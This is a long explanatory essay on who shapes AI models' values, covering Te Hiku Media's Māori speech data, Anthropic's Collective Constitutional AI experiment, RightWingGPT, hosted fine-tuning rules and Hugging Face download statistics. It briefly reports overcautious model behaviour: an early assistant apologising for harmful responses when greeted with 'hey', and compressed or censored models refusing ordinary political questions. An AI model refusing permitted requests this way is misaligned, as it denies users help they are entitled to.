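The MIT and Apache licences give a radio station and a technology giant the same permissions, but a developer can publish on other terms. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires some larger businesses to negotiate with Moonshot AI but exempts small users. Such terms help only if the developer can detect violations and afford to enforce the licence, which is easier for Moonshot AI than for a tribal broadcaster.

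The claim that benefit grows with resources is only partly true. What matters is how much better off each party is than it would have been without the release. If a large company gains G₁ and a small community gains G₂, the gap between them changes by

G₁ − G₂.

When Mozilla published DeepSpeech, companies that already had good speech recognition gained little. Te Hiku had recordings but no software to train on them, and DeepSpeech let it build its first Māori speech recogniser. Te Hiku's gain (G₂) was probably larger than the companies' (G₁), so the gap between them narrowed.

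Publishing Te Hiku's recordings would probably have the opposite effect, because it would most help large companies, which have processors, engineers and customers but lack good Māori speech. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, of which 1,381 were in Māori. Te Hiku's training set, though partly English, is more than three times as large as that Māori portion, and its staff have checked the transcripts.

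More accurate transcription from a large company would help many Māori speakers. But Te Hiku has two reasons to care about falling further behind such a company, even if both are better off. Schools and broadcasters that buy the large company's product may stop supporting a local one, and learners may copy the mistakes that the large company's product makes. With about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, the language is small enough for a popular tool to influence how people speak and write it.

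### The station's own use of open tools

Te Hiku could not have built its system so cheaply if Mozilla and Nvidia had also kept their work to themselves. It has even benefited from OpenAI's Whisper, which it condemns. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), Te Hiku's staff objected to the use of Māori speech in the model. Willison (2023) quotes their question about who gave OpenAI the right to build on indigenous data and "then open source the derivation".

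They also fine-tuned Whisper on Te Hiku's recordings, and its error rate fell substantially, according to a summary by Best of AI. The new version added punctuation and transcribed speech more exactly, but the staff still refused to deploy it, on ethical grounds. Because OpenAI had published the weights, the staff could run this experiment without sending the recordings to anyone. A closed service would have required uploading them, and Te Hiku warned in its 2022 article that uploading content to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works.

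A small group can therefore gain more from an open model than from any closed service. In *Openness in AI development*, published by the digital-rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) similarly argues that openness can increase people's agency over AI.

Te Hiku's position is still consistent, because Mozilla chose to publish its own software, whereas the volunteers recorded their phrases on the understanding that Te Hiku would guard the recordings. Te Hiku's argument supports withholding scarce community data much better than it supports keeping general-purpose models closed. Restricting its own tools is harder to justify, since other Polynesian communities might gain as much from them as Te Hiku gained from DeepSpeech. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reported in November 2025 that Papa Reo aims to help smaller indigenous communities build their own speech tools and keep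 control of their data. But those communities need Te Hiku's cooperation, whereas Te Hiku could simply download DeepSpeech.

Whisper also shows a disadvantage of open weights. Nobody can recall them, which protects people who retrain a model from its original developer but also prevents a community from withdrawing its language. In *Māori language governance & removal*, the Hugging Face user mmitchell proposed that OpenAI retrain and re-release Whisper without Māori. Even if OpenAI did this, existing copies would be unchanged.

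### What permission costs

Te Hiku Media decides each request individually, which takes time. The station says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team cannot respond to everyone and gives priority to indigenous communities and those who support them. A Māori student with a good idea might wait a long time for an answer.

People without access have to use poorer data. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* describes a version of Whisper fine-tuned on FLEURS, the dataset that Duncan and colleagues criticise, with a word error rate of 30.5 per cent. The tests differ, so this is not directly comparable with Te Hiku's 10 per cent, but it suggests what an outsider can expect from a quick attempt with public data.

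Te Hiku's approach has nevertheless spread. Te Taka Keegan's team at the University of Waikato used the open tool Piper and less than eight hours of recordings to create a synthetic voice. The university's *A voice for the future* calls it the first AI-generated voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. In 2026 Keegan was discussing guardianship of the model with three tribes instead of publishing it. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, had donated a year of hosting and computing. The tribes may get authority over the voice before they have a way to pay for running it.

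### From recordings to values

Who holds the data matters at least as much for values as for speech. Suppose a tribe wants an assistant to keep certain genealogies from people who have no right to them. The training examples would need to show which requests to refuse, and might contain some of the protected knowledge. Publishing them would make it easier for outsiders to check the result, but could disclose that knowledge. A test like the one used for R1 1776, which counted refusals as failures, would also give this assistant a bad score for doing what the tribe wanted.

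Local judges also matter. The dialect error, like the factual mistakes in R1 1776's answers, went with a good overall score, and only someone with the right knowledge would notice it. A community that uses a large company's AI judge may save months of work but miss the faults it cares about most.

Other parts of Te Hiku's experience do not apply to retraining an assistant's values. A recording usually has a correct transcript, and two specialists can listen again until they agree on it. People may never agree on what an assistant should tell a young woman whose grandparents oppose her marriage. The five tribes could authorise someone to choose an answer, but that would not make all their members agree with it.

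Recordings also come from particular people, who can set conditions on their use, whereas nobody owns a value such as respect for elders. A company that trains its assistant to respect elders takes nothing away from Māori. The complaint would be that the company had misrepresented Māori values or claimed to speak for people it had not asked.

### Fine-tuning a language model in Māori

A University of Waikato report, *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, describes an attempt to fine-tune open language models for Māori on local machines. The project is close to an example of a small community retraining a model on its own norms, but its experiments concerned only language and knowledge.

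The researchers mainly used consumer graphics cards with 11 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning Llama 2 took 13 to 14 gigabytes with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so it fitted on a single 24-gigabyte card. Good training examples were much harder to find. The team ran about 30 per cent of the Alpaca dataset through Google Translate and added short Wikipedia texts on Māori gods and tribes. It made further examples from university theses by treating one sentence as a question and the next as its answer.

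The results were poor. The fine-tuned Llama 2 sometimes replied in English, and once repeated the word "momo" until it ran out of space. It also stated that India and Asia had signed the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. InternLM2, a Chinese model, translated questions into English instead of answering them. The researchers mostly blamed poor or limited data. They stopped fine-tuning and instead gave unmodified models documents to consult.

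Even a better translation of these examples would not have reflected a Māori outlook, because an OpenAI model had written the original Alpaca answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on those answers shifted models' opinions, so an assistant trained on the Waikato data might have expressed an American company's judgements in fluent Māori.

The team fine-tuned models from 2024 or earlier, and the report notes that some newer ones are already highly proficient in Māori. A community that starts from one of those could focus on the judgements it wants to teach. Te Hiku's eight A100s have at least 320 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to fully fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights. The station would still need people to write the examples and assess the answers. In *Māori-Led AI*, Tukaki (2026) reports a new partnership that aims to base AI on tikanga, or Māori custom, which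 would bring this work much closer to a model's values.

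## Collective Constitutional AI, where the public chose and a lab trained

In 2023 about 1,000 Americans helped write the principles for an experimental version of Claude, Anthropic's closed model. They needed no data, processors or technical skills, and they did not receive the model's weights. If they gained real authority over the model's values, then open weights are not the only way to give the public that authority.

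Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into technology. CIP saw promise in Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, because written principles let people steer a model directly and understand the rules it is meant to follow. Anthropic first reported the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* in October 2023, and a 2024 paper of the same name (Huang, Liao and colleagues) gives more detail.

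### Voting on rules for a chatbot

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had submitted confused statements. In March 2023 only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so this rule probably excluded a large part of the public.

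The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples and asked for at least 30 votes before anyone could add a new one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The organisers give an average of 34 per person, which looks like the average per statement.)

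These participants had more influence than the Swiss residents who rated a finished charter for Apertus, because they could propose their own rules. But they could not discuss the statements with one another, and Huang and colleagues think discussion might have produced more considered views.

### From votes to a constitution

CIP's moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, along with requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements.

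The team ranked these by a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, of 708 and 386 people before the team removed invalid entries. The score of a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s),

where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. The team kept statements that scored at least about 0.723, which takes roughly 85 per cent support in both groups. A statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 70 per cent in the smaller one would score 0.665 and fail, although about 86 per cent of all participants agreed with it.

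*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the formula is stricter because either group could block a statement that most participants liked. The formula does not protect a minority too small to form a voting group. If ten of the 1,002 participants had belonged to a small church, they could not have blocked a principle or secured one that only they wanted.

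The team took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they were confident that training would work with a constitution of that length. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements received about 140. With that few votes, chance could move a score by about 0.1 in either direction, so it probably decided whether some statements were included.

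The filter also removed the most divisive subjects. It excluded a statement that put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic presents them as examples of conflicting public statements, but both were among the organisers' own 21 examples. A constitution made this way contains what nearly everyone already accepts and leaves out the disputes that would make a community want its own model.

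The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). The two documents shared roughly half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

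### How the public's model differed

In Constitutional AI, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and training then rewards the assistant for giving the preferred kind of answer. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, a small commercial version of Claude. The table shows their scores on academic subjects and school mathematics, and Elo scores from human raters who compared their answers.

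| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 | 0 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 | 0 |

Public input did not measurably reduce the model's abilities. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means that raters would prefer one model's answers about 53 per cent of the time. Anthropic's 2023 report found no significant difference in harmlessness, while the 2024 paper calls the gap only just significant. The paper also labels the same score "harmfulness" in one place, so it is unclear which model did better.

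The clearest difference was on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance, though Anthropic describes the overall difference as small. The public's principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability.

The public's choices hardly changed the model's political leaning. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those that Americans of different political views gave in opinion polls, both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. The public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group than the other model, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Asking a representative sample of Americans did not make the model's politics more representative, perhaps because the filter had removed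 the statements on which political groups disagreed.

The public's model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this. The team also trained only one model on each constitution. Repeating the exercise with another 1,000 people would show how much of the reduction in bias came from public input and how much from chance features of this one set of principles.

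### The decisions the lab kept

The participants proposed rules and voted on them. Anthropic and CIP made the other decisions, several of which affected the model's values.

| Decision | What Anthropic and CIP chose |
|---|---|
| Who took part | US adults who already knew something about AI |
| Which statements counted | 275 of the 1,127 submitted |
| How much agreement a principle needed | Enough to leave 95 ideas |
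| How to treat repeated ideas | Merge them |
| Which prompts to train on | The same set for both constitutions |
| How to balance safety and helpfulness | Less weight on safety than in the first attempt |
| What to do with the model | Study it, with no announced release |

Merging statements reduced the weight of popular ideas. For example, ten statements about bias and objectivity became four principles, while Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". Anthropic is unsure that merging was right, since keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better. It also calls using the shared set of prompts "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of them.

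The balance between safety and helpfulness affected every conversation. An early version of the assistant answered "hey" by apologizing for its inappropriate and harmful responses, so the engineers reduced the weight of the safety data. That was a sensible fix, but it also determined how cautious the assistant would be, and the participants had no vote on it.

The organisers had told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but Anthropic had not committed to releasing the resulting model. In 2024, Anthropic did add one principle, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 and credited the experiment for it.

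The project also needed rare expertise. Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained the models without help from the people who invented the method. Code such as Open Character Training's has since made similar training available to much smaller teams.

### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has a Collective Alignment team to gather public feedback and build it into the company's systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*. OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects.

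OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. This is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' than the text alone would.

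Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals, and the company chose which to adopt through an internal review. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to narrower audiences, but the company refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had better safeguards.

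OpenAI had reasonable grounds for caution, because participants ranked answers to individual prompts without being asked to weigh wider effects, such as how millions of tailored political messages might affect an election. Even so, the company could overrule participants, and it did not ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also released about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion in favor of relevant Islamic context and another against religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The short version drops both but requires the answer to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short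 version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A Senegalese group with an open model could instead choose its own criteria from the full list.

In 2026 OpenAI was still investing in this kind of public feedback, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*. That January, Anthropic replaced its constitution with a much longer one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Its listed authors are Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and other contributors, and its acknowledgements include external reviewers.

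The legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects that the new constitution does not mention the 2023 experiment, although Anthropic had shown that public participation was feasible. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), he argues that publishing a constitution shows a company's intentions but does not make the company answerable to the people affected. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so even if the public had written it, their choices would not necessarily have applied to the models Anthropic supplies to the US military.

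Some of the people involved expect stronger forms of public control. Speaking personally in March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of the constitution, suggested that such documents might one day go through official democratic processes. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of labs and governments, to decide how fast AI should develop. A similar assembly could write a model's constitution.

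### RightWingGPT and the $300 model

A customer who can fine-tune a hosted model has more say over its values than someone who votes on them. In February 2023 the researcher David Rozado fine-tuned Davinci, a closed OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, to express conservative views. Rozado, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), described the resulting model as favouring traditional families, Christian values and low taxes, and opposing drug legalisation and government regulation.

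The training data contained 5,282 prompt-answer pairs. Rozado selected the answers by hand, some from common conservative opinions and from thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, according to Scanalyst's *The Crazy Years*. Another OpenAI model then rephrased the examples to enlarge the set.

Rozado's own report for the Manhattan Institute, *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems*, supports the reported price, giving a computing cost of $300. A summary on the web forum Scanalyst puts it at under $300, including trial runs and testing. Neither figure includes Rozado's time. In a later project, Rozado built left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $2,000 in total, according to *How Chatbots became Political*.

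RightWingGPT consistently gave right-leaning answers to political questions, whereas ChatGPT had leaned left on most of the 15 political tests Rozado gave it. This is good evidence that a few thousand examples can change a model's stated opinions. It is weaker evidence of a deep change, because Kamal and colleagues found that scores on a popular political questionnaire also shift after training on neutral text. Rozado also started from a model related to ChatGPT, so did not have to reverse ChatGPT's own training.

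Rozado could afford to train RightWingGPT but not to host it for the public. No one else could have taken over the hosting, because only OpenAI had the weights. In January 2024 OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them. Anyone who wanted RightWingGPT back would have had to train it again on a model OpenAI offered at the time.

### What closed providers allow

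OpenAI and Google have offered hosted fine-tuning for some of their closed models, and Amazon has offered it for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model. The provider chooses which models to offer, which methods to support and which uses to forbid. Customers can also put values in a prompt, but the small models in Open Character Training often stopped acting in character when the character came only from a prompt.

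OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised developers more freedom to customise the company's models within fixed guardrails. Developers may change the assistant's style, set content preferences and give it specialised roles, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. They may not present an assistant as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda. These rules would forbid a secretly conservative assistant but probably allow an openly conservative one.

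*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out the hierarchy of rules. OpenAI's platform rules override the developer's instructions, which override the user's. The platform rules prohibit helping with targeted political manipulation, and most people would support that ban. But a customer has to accept all the platform rules, including any that OpenAI adds later.

### A voice or a copy

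A participant in a lab's consultation, a customer of hosted fine-tuning and a holder of open weights have different kinds of authority.

| | Participant in a lab's process | Customer of a closed model | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they contribute | An hour or so of their time | Examples and fees | Examples, computing power and skills |
| Who has the final say on values | The lab | The customer, within the provider's rules | The holder, within the licence |
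| Who can end the arrangement | The lab | The provider | Nobody can recall the copy |
| Who uses the result | Potentially all the lab's users | People the customer can afford to serve | People the holder can attract and serve |

The main argument for giving the public a voice is how many people it could affect. Most people will never retrain a model or look for one that someone else has retrained. They will use a popular assistant with its default settings, so a small change to those settings can matter more than complete control of a model with a few hundred users. A consultation can also give a retired farmer the same vote as a software engineer, who would get much more use out of downloaded weights. And the same constitution can guide the training of every new model, so participants don't have to choose between their values and the latest capabilities.

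A defender of this route can also argue that a power can be real even if it is revocable. The UK Parliament could legally repeal the act that created the Scottish Parliament, yet few people would say that Scotland's devolved powers are fictitious. But Scotland's parliament has those powers by law, and ministers in London cannot simply ignore its decisions, whereas participants in the labs' consultations have had no such protection.

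A government could give citizens authority over a model's values without giving them its weights. A law might require a lab to train its main assistant on a constitution written by an independent assembly, and let outsiders test whether the assistant followed it. The claim that only people with the weights can have this authority is therefore too strong as a general claim, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has bound itself to accept the public's decision.

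The case for open weights is strongest for groups that cannot hope to win a vote. A religious community with 1 per cent of the population would have about ten members in a sample of 1,002, too few to get a distinctive principle past a filter that requires broad agreement. With a downloaded model, the community needs nobody else's agreement, and the computing costs little if the model is small. It can also keep the retrained model even if the original developer disapproves.

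A community can retrain an open model on its own values with little effect on other people, because those who prefer a different assistant can keep using one. In a lab's consultation, everyone has to agree on the same defaults. Open weights therefore suit communities that want different values, but rules that a shared assistant has to apply to everyone are better decided by a vote.

But the community needs skilled people as well as a computer, and it has no authority over the assistants its members use at work or their children use at school. If those assistants dismiss the community's beliefs, having a better assistant at home solves only part of the problem.

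People can also combine the two routes. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains the full text of the principles, so participants who were disappointed that Anthropic never released the model could train an open one on those principles. They would get an assistant that no lab could overrule, but Claude's users would notice no difference.

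## Hugging Face downloads as evidence of who adapts open models

The best evidence on who usually adapts open models comes from Hugging Face, where most developers of open models publish them and anyone can upload an adapted copy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the platform's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to internal records but also has an interest in open models looking important.

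### Which downloads count

A download is a request for a file, and software makes many such requests automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, fetches a small, outdated model called OPT-125M in its routine tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the platform but only 2.4 per cent of downloads.

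For most of their results, they also counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. This limits the influence of older models, which can make up a large share of downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that the platform's most downloaded model in July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an older model that helps programs search text. It had 255 million downloads, 9 per cent of the total for the top 3,000 models. But the rule also excludes downloads by people who deliberately choose an older model. CENIA published Latam-GPT nearly two years after Meta released its base model, Llama 3.1, and a similar project that downloaded Llama 3.1 today would not be counted.

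Hired annotators recorded the size, training method and data of the 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most popular in at least one week. These models account for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Hugging Face's spring review (2026) attributes the same percentage to only 200 models, apparently by mistake. The study's figures on types of developer come from the annotated sample, so they describe only popular models.

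### Who gets the credit

If a student fine-tunes a Llama model and uploads the result, its downloads could be credited to the student or to Meta. Longpre and colleagues count downloads both ways. In the second method, which they call recursive attribution, they trace a model back through its listed parents to the original and credit that model's developer. They follow the first parent if a model lists several, and credit the uploader if it lists none.

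They measure concentration with two indices from economics. If sᵢ is developer i's share of downloads and there are n developers, then

Herfindahl-Hirschman index = Σ sᵢ²

Gini coefficient = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / 2n

The first index is 1 when one developer has every download and close to 0 when many developers have small, equal shares. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 as they become more unequal.

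Suppose there are 100 downloads. Lab A's own model gets 40 and Lab B's gets 20. A student's fine-tuned version of Lab A's model gets 20, and a compressed copy of it that a volunteer uploaded gets the other 20.

| Credit goes to | Lab A | Lab B | Student | Volunteer | Herfindahl-Hirschman | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Developer of the original | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

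The same downloads look fairly dispersed by the first method and highly concentrated by the second. The Gini coefficient also depends on who is on the list. Removing the student and the volunteer, who have no downloads in the second row, lowers it from 0.65 to 0.30 but leaves the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 0.68. Dropping the platform's least popular models therefore lowers the Gini coefficient but hardly affects the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

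### Companies lose their majority

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90 per cent. The next table shows how each developer type's share changed among the annotated models.

| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
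| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

People without an employer's name on their account now supply as large a share of popular downloads as companies do, which counts against the view that open models are useful only to rich firms and states. When Longpre and colleagues credit downloads of adapted models to the developers of the originals, the share of downloads held by developers outside the top 20 still rises from about 20 per cent to more than 50. However, the study traces which model derives from which only within its annotated sample, so it probably counts many adaptations outside that sample as originals.

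Three quarters of the decline in companies' share of downloads had happened by 2023, after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Image generators rose from 0.3 to 28 per cent of downloads, and thousands of people made add-ons for them, often to produce a particular artistic style. In 2025 text generators' share rose from 12.5 to 20.3 per cent, but unaffiliated users' share fell slightly. The evidence that individuals can compete with companies is therefore much stronger for image generators than for assistants.

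A few accounts also make up much of the users' share. In the study's all-time ranking, unaffiliated users have 38.7 per cent of downloads, and two of these users, Bingsu and lllyasviel, together have 10 per cent. Bingsu's most popular upload, adetailer, finds faces and hands in generated images so that other software can redraw them. Universities, which have more expertise than most individuals, gained no share.

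### The repackagers

The concentration of downloads began to rise again in 2025. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds the same rise when it counts only downloads in a model's first six months. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen received 14 per cent of downloads. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models received over 22 per cent.

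Repackagers convert models into formats that ordinary computers can run, usually by compressing them. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent of downloads, more than any other developer on the list. It prepares models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on personal computers. The other two repackagers are comfy, which serves users of an image-making program, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers.

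The study's ranking puts lmstudio-community in the "international or online" category, which has 23.8 per cent of recent downloads. This one account supplies more than two thirds of the category, and a commercial company makes the program the account serves. The ranking also credits downloads to the uploader, so a compressed copy of a DeepSeek model on lmstudio-community counts for that account rather than DeepSeek. The 14 per cent for DeepSeek and Qwen therefore understates how much people rely on the two developers.

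Repackagers decide which models are easy to run on a laptop, and Hugging Face says intermediaries like these now "steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". They do not try to change a model's values, but compression can do so by accident, as when a smaller version of R1 1776 began refusing political questions again. An organisation that downloads a compressed model therefore has to trust the repackager as well as the developer.

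Some repackagers also provide the starting point for further training. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune copies of models, is the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google, according to a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026 quoted by Constellation Research. Many of these derivatives extend Alibaba's Qwen models, so counting only the immediate parent would miss Alibaba's part in them.

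### Two counts of one year

Longpre and colleagues also run a public dashboard that counts raw downloads, including repeat downloads of a model by the same person on the same day. The table compares the study's figures with the dashboard's figures for 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

| Origin of the model | Study, August 2024 to August 2025 | Dashboard, 2025 |
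|---|---|---|
| China | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| United States | 15.8% | 27.9% |
| Unaffiliated users | 33.8% | 13.9% |
| International or online | 23.8% | 7.2% |

The periods differ by some months, but that can hardly explain such large gaps. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) points to repeat downloads. Some people download a model again each time they use it, and others do so to make it look popular. LM Studio users need to download a model only once.

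Individuals account for either a third or a seventh of downloads, depending on how one counts repeat downloads. The study's count is better for estimating how many people chose a model. The raw count may better reflect heavy use, since a business that starts new servers every hour will download the same files repeatedly, but it also includes a lot of automated testing.

Most newer figures are based on raw download counts. In March 2026 Hugging Face put the Chinese share of the previous year's downloads at 41 per cent. Its summer report counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far in 2026, while Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*.

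### Three downloads in a hundred

The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, about 17 times the average for earlier years. The median had only 406 million, up from 326 million in 2023. A handful of downloads can produce such a gap. If 97 people download a model with 0.4 billion parameters and three download DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion, the mean is

(97 × 0.4 + 3 × 671) / 100 ≈ 20.5 billion,

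while the median is still 0.4 billion. R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size, together received 3.8 per cent of recent downloads in the study's ranking. That is from a somewhat different sample, but it suggests that two models account for most of the increase in the mean.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that the gap is widening between a small group with powerful hardware and typical users, whose computing resources have grown only modestly. This is plausible because very large models need so much memory. But the median is weak evidence of who can retrain an assistant, because many of the smallest models only sort or search text.

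*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives more useful figures because it counts only language models, about 1,500 of them. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion make up a third. Maiya and colleagues retrained models of this size with LoRA. Most downloads are therefore of language models that a small team could retrain, which supports the advocates of open weights.

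### Less training data to inspect

Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in the period up to 2022 to 39.8 per cent in 2025 (given as 39 in their text). The share going to models that disclose nothing about their data rose from 9.8 to 43.1 per cent, exceeding the share for models with public data for the first time.

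Part of the fall reflects a change in what people download. Up to 2022, three quarters of downloads were of models that classify or search text, and developers often trained these on well-known public collections. By 2025, such models made up less than a quarter of downloads. The figures therefore don't show that individual developers became more secretive. Still, fewer of the models that people now download are like Apertus in letting outsiders trace a stance to its source.

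### What the figures say about values

Only models that produce text can give advice about a marriage or an opinion on immigration. Text generators and models that generate several kinds of media together had less than a quarter of the popular downloads in 2025. The study also records how developers made each model, but not why. Models compressed by quantization, the usual method, accounted for 12.2 per cent of downloads, models fine-tuned on instructions for 6.5 per cent, and models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback for 4.1 per cent. The last two methods can change a model's values, but companies also use them for their own releases, so these percentages don't measure retraining by outsiders.

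The ten most downloaded models in the study's last year include DeepSeek's own releases, components of image and video generators, and compressed copies of small Llama and Qwen assistants. None of the ten was retrained to change its values, though there may still be many such models further down the list.

Download counts also don't measure how much a model is used. A hospital that downloads a model once and uses it for all its patients adds one download, while a test server that fetches the same model every day adds 365 a year. Qwen leads in downloads, but in January 2026 DeepSeek and Xiaomi together accounted for 58 per cent of the open-model text processed through OpenRouter's marketplace, according to Lambert and Brand. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure because its customers and models are not typical, so neither ranking establishes who uses which models.

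Open models also account for a minority of AI use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that puts them at 20 per cent of usage by volume of text and 4 per cent of revenue. Even if control over the values of open models were completely dispersed, most users would still be using models whose values closed developers had chosen.

Some writers nevertheless draw conclusions about values from the download figures. In *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, Kaffee, who co-led the study, argues that the open ecosystem will help determine which cultural assumptions models encode. The Decoder goes further and says that anyone who runs a Chinese model imports Chinese propaganda.

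Kaffee's claim is reasonable because someone who only compresses a model, or teaches it to fill in forms, will probably keep most of its original values. The Decoder's claim is too general. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, hardly ever refused the political questions that R1 censored. A large Chinese share of downloads shows that many people start from Chinese developers' choices, but finding out what those choices were requires testing each model.

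### The closest measurements so far

To find out who changes models' values, researchers would have to count the derivatives that behave differently from their base models, and record who made each one and how many people use it. No published study does this, but two approximate parts of it.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranges 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees and traces how traits pass from a model to its descendants. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, has 146 descendants, many made by independent developers. The same method could trace a stance on immigration through a family tree if someone had tested the models for it.

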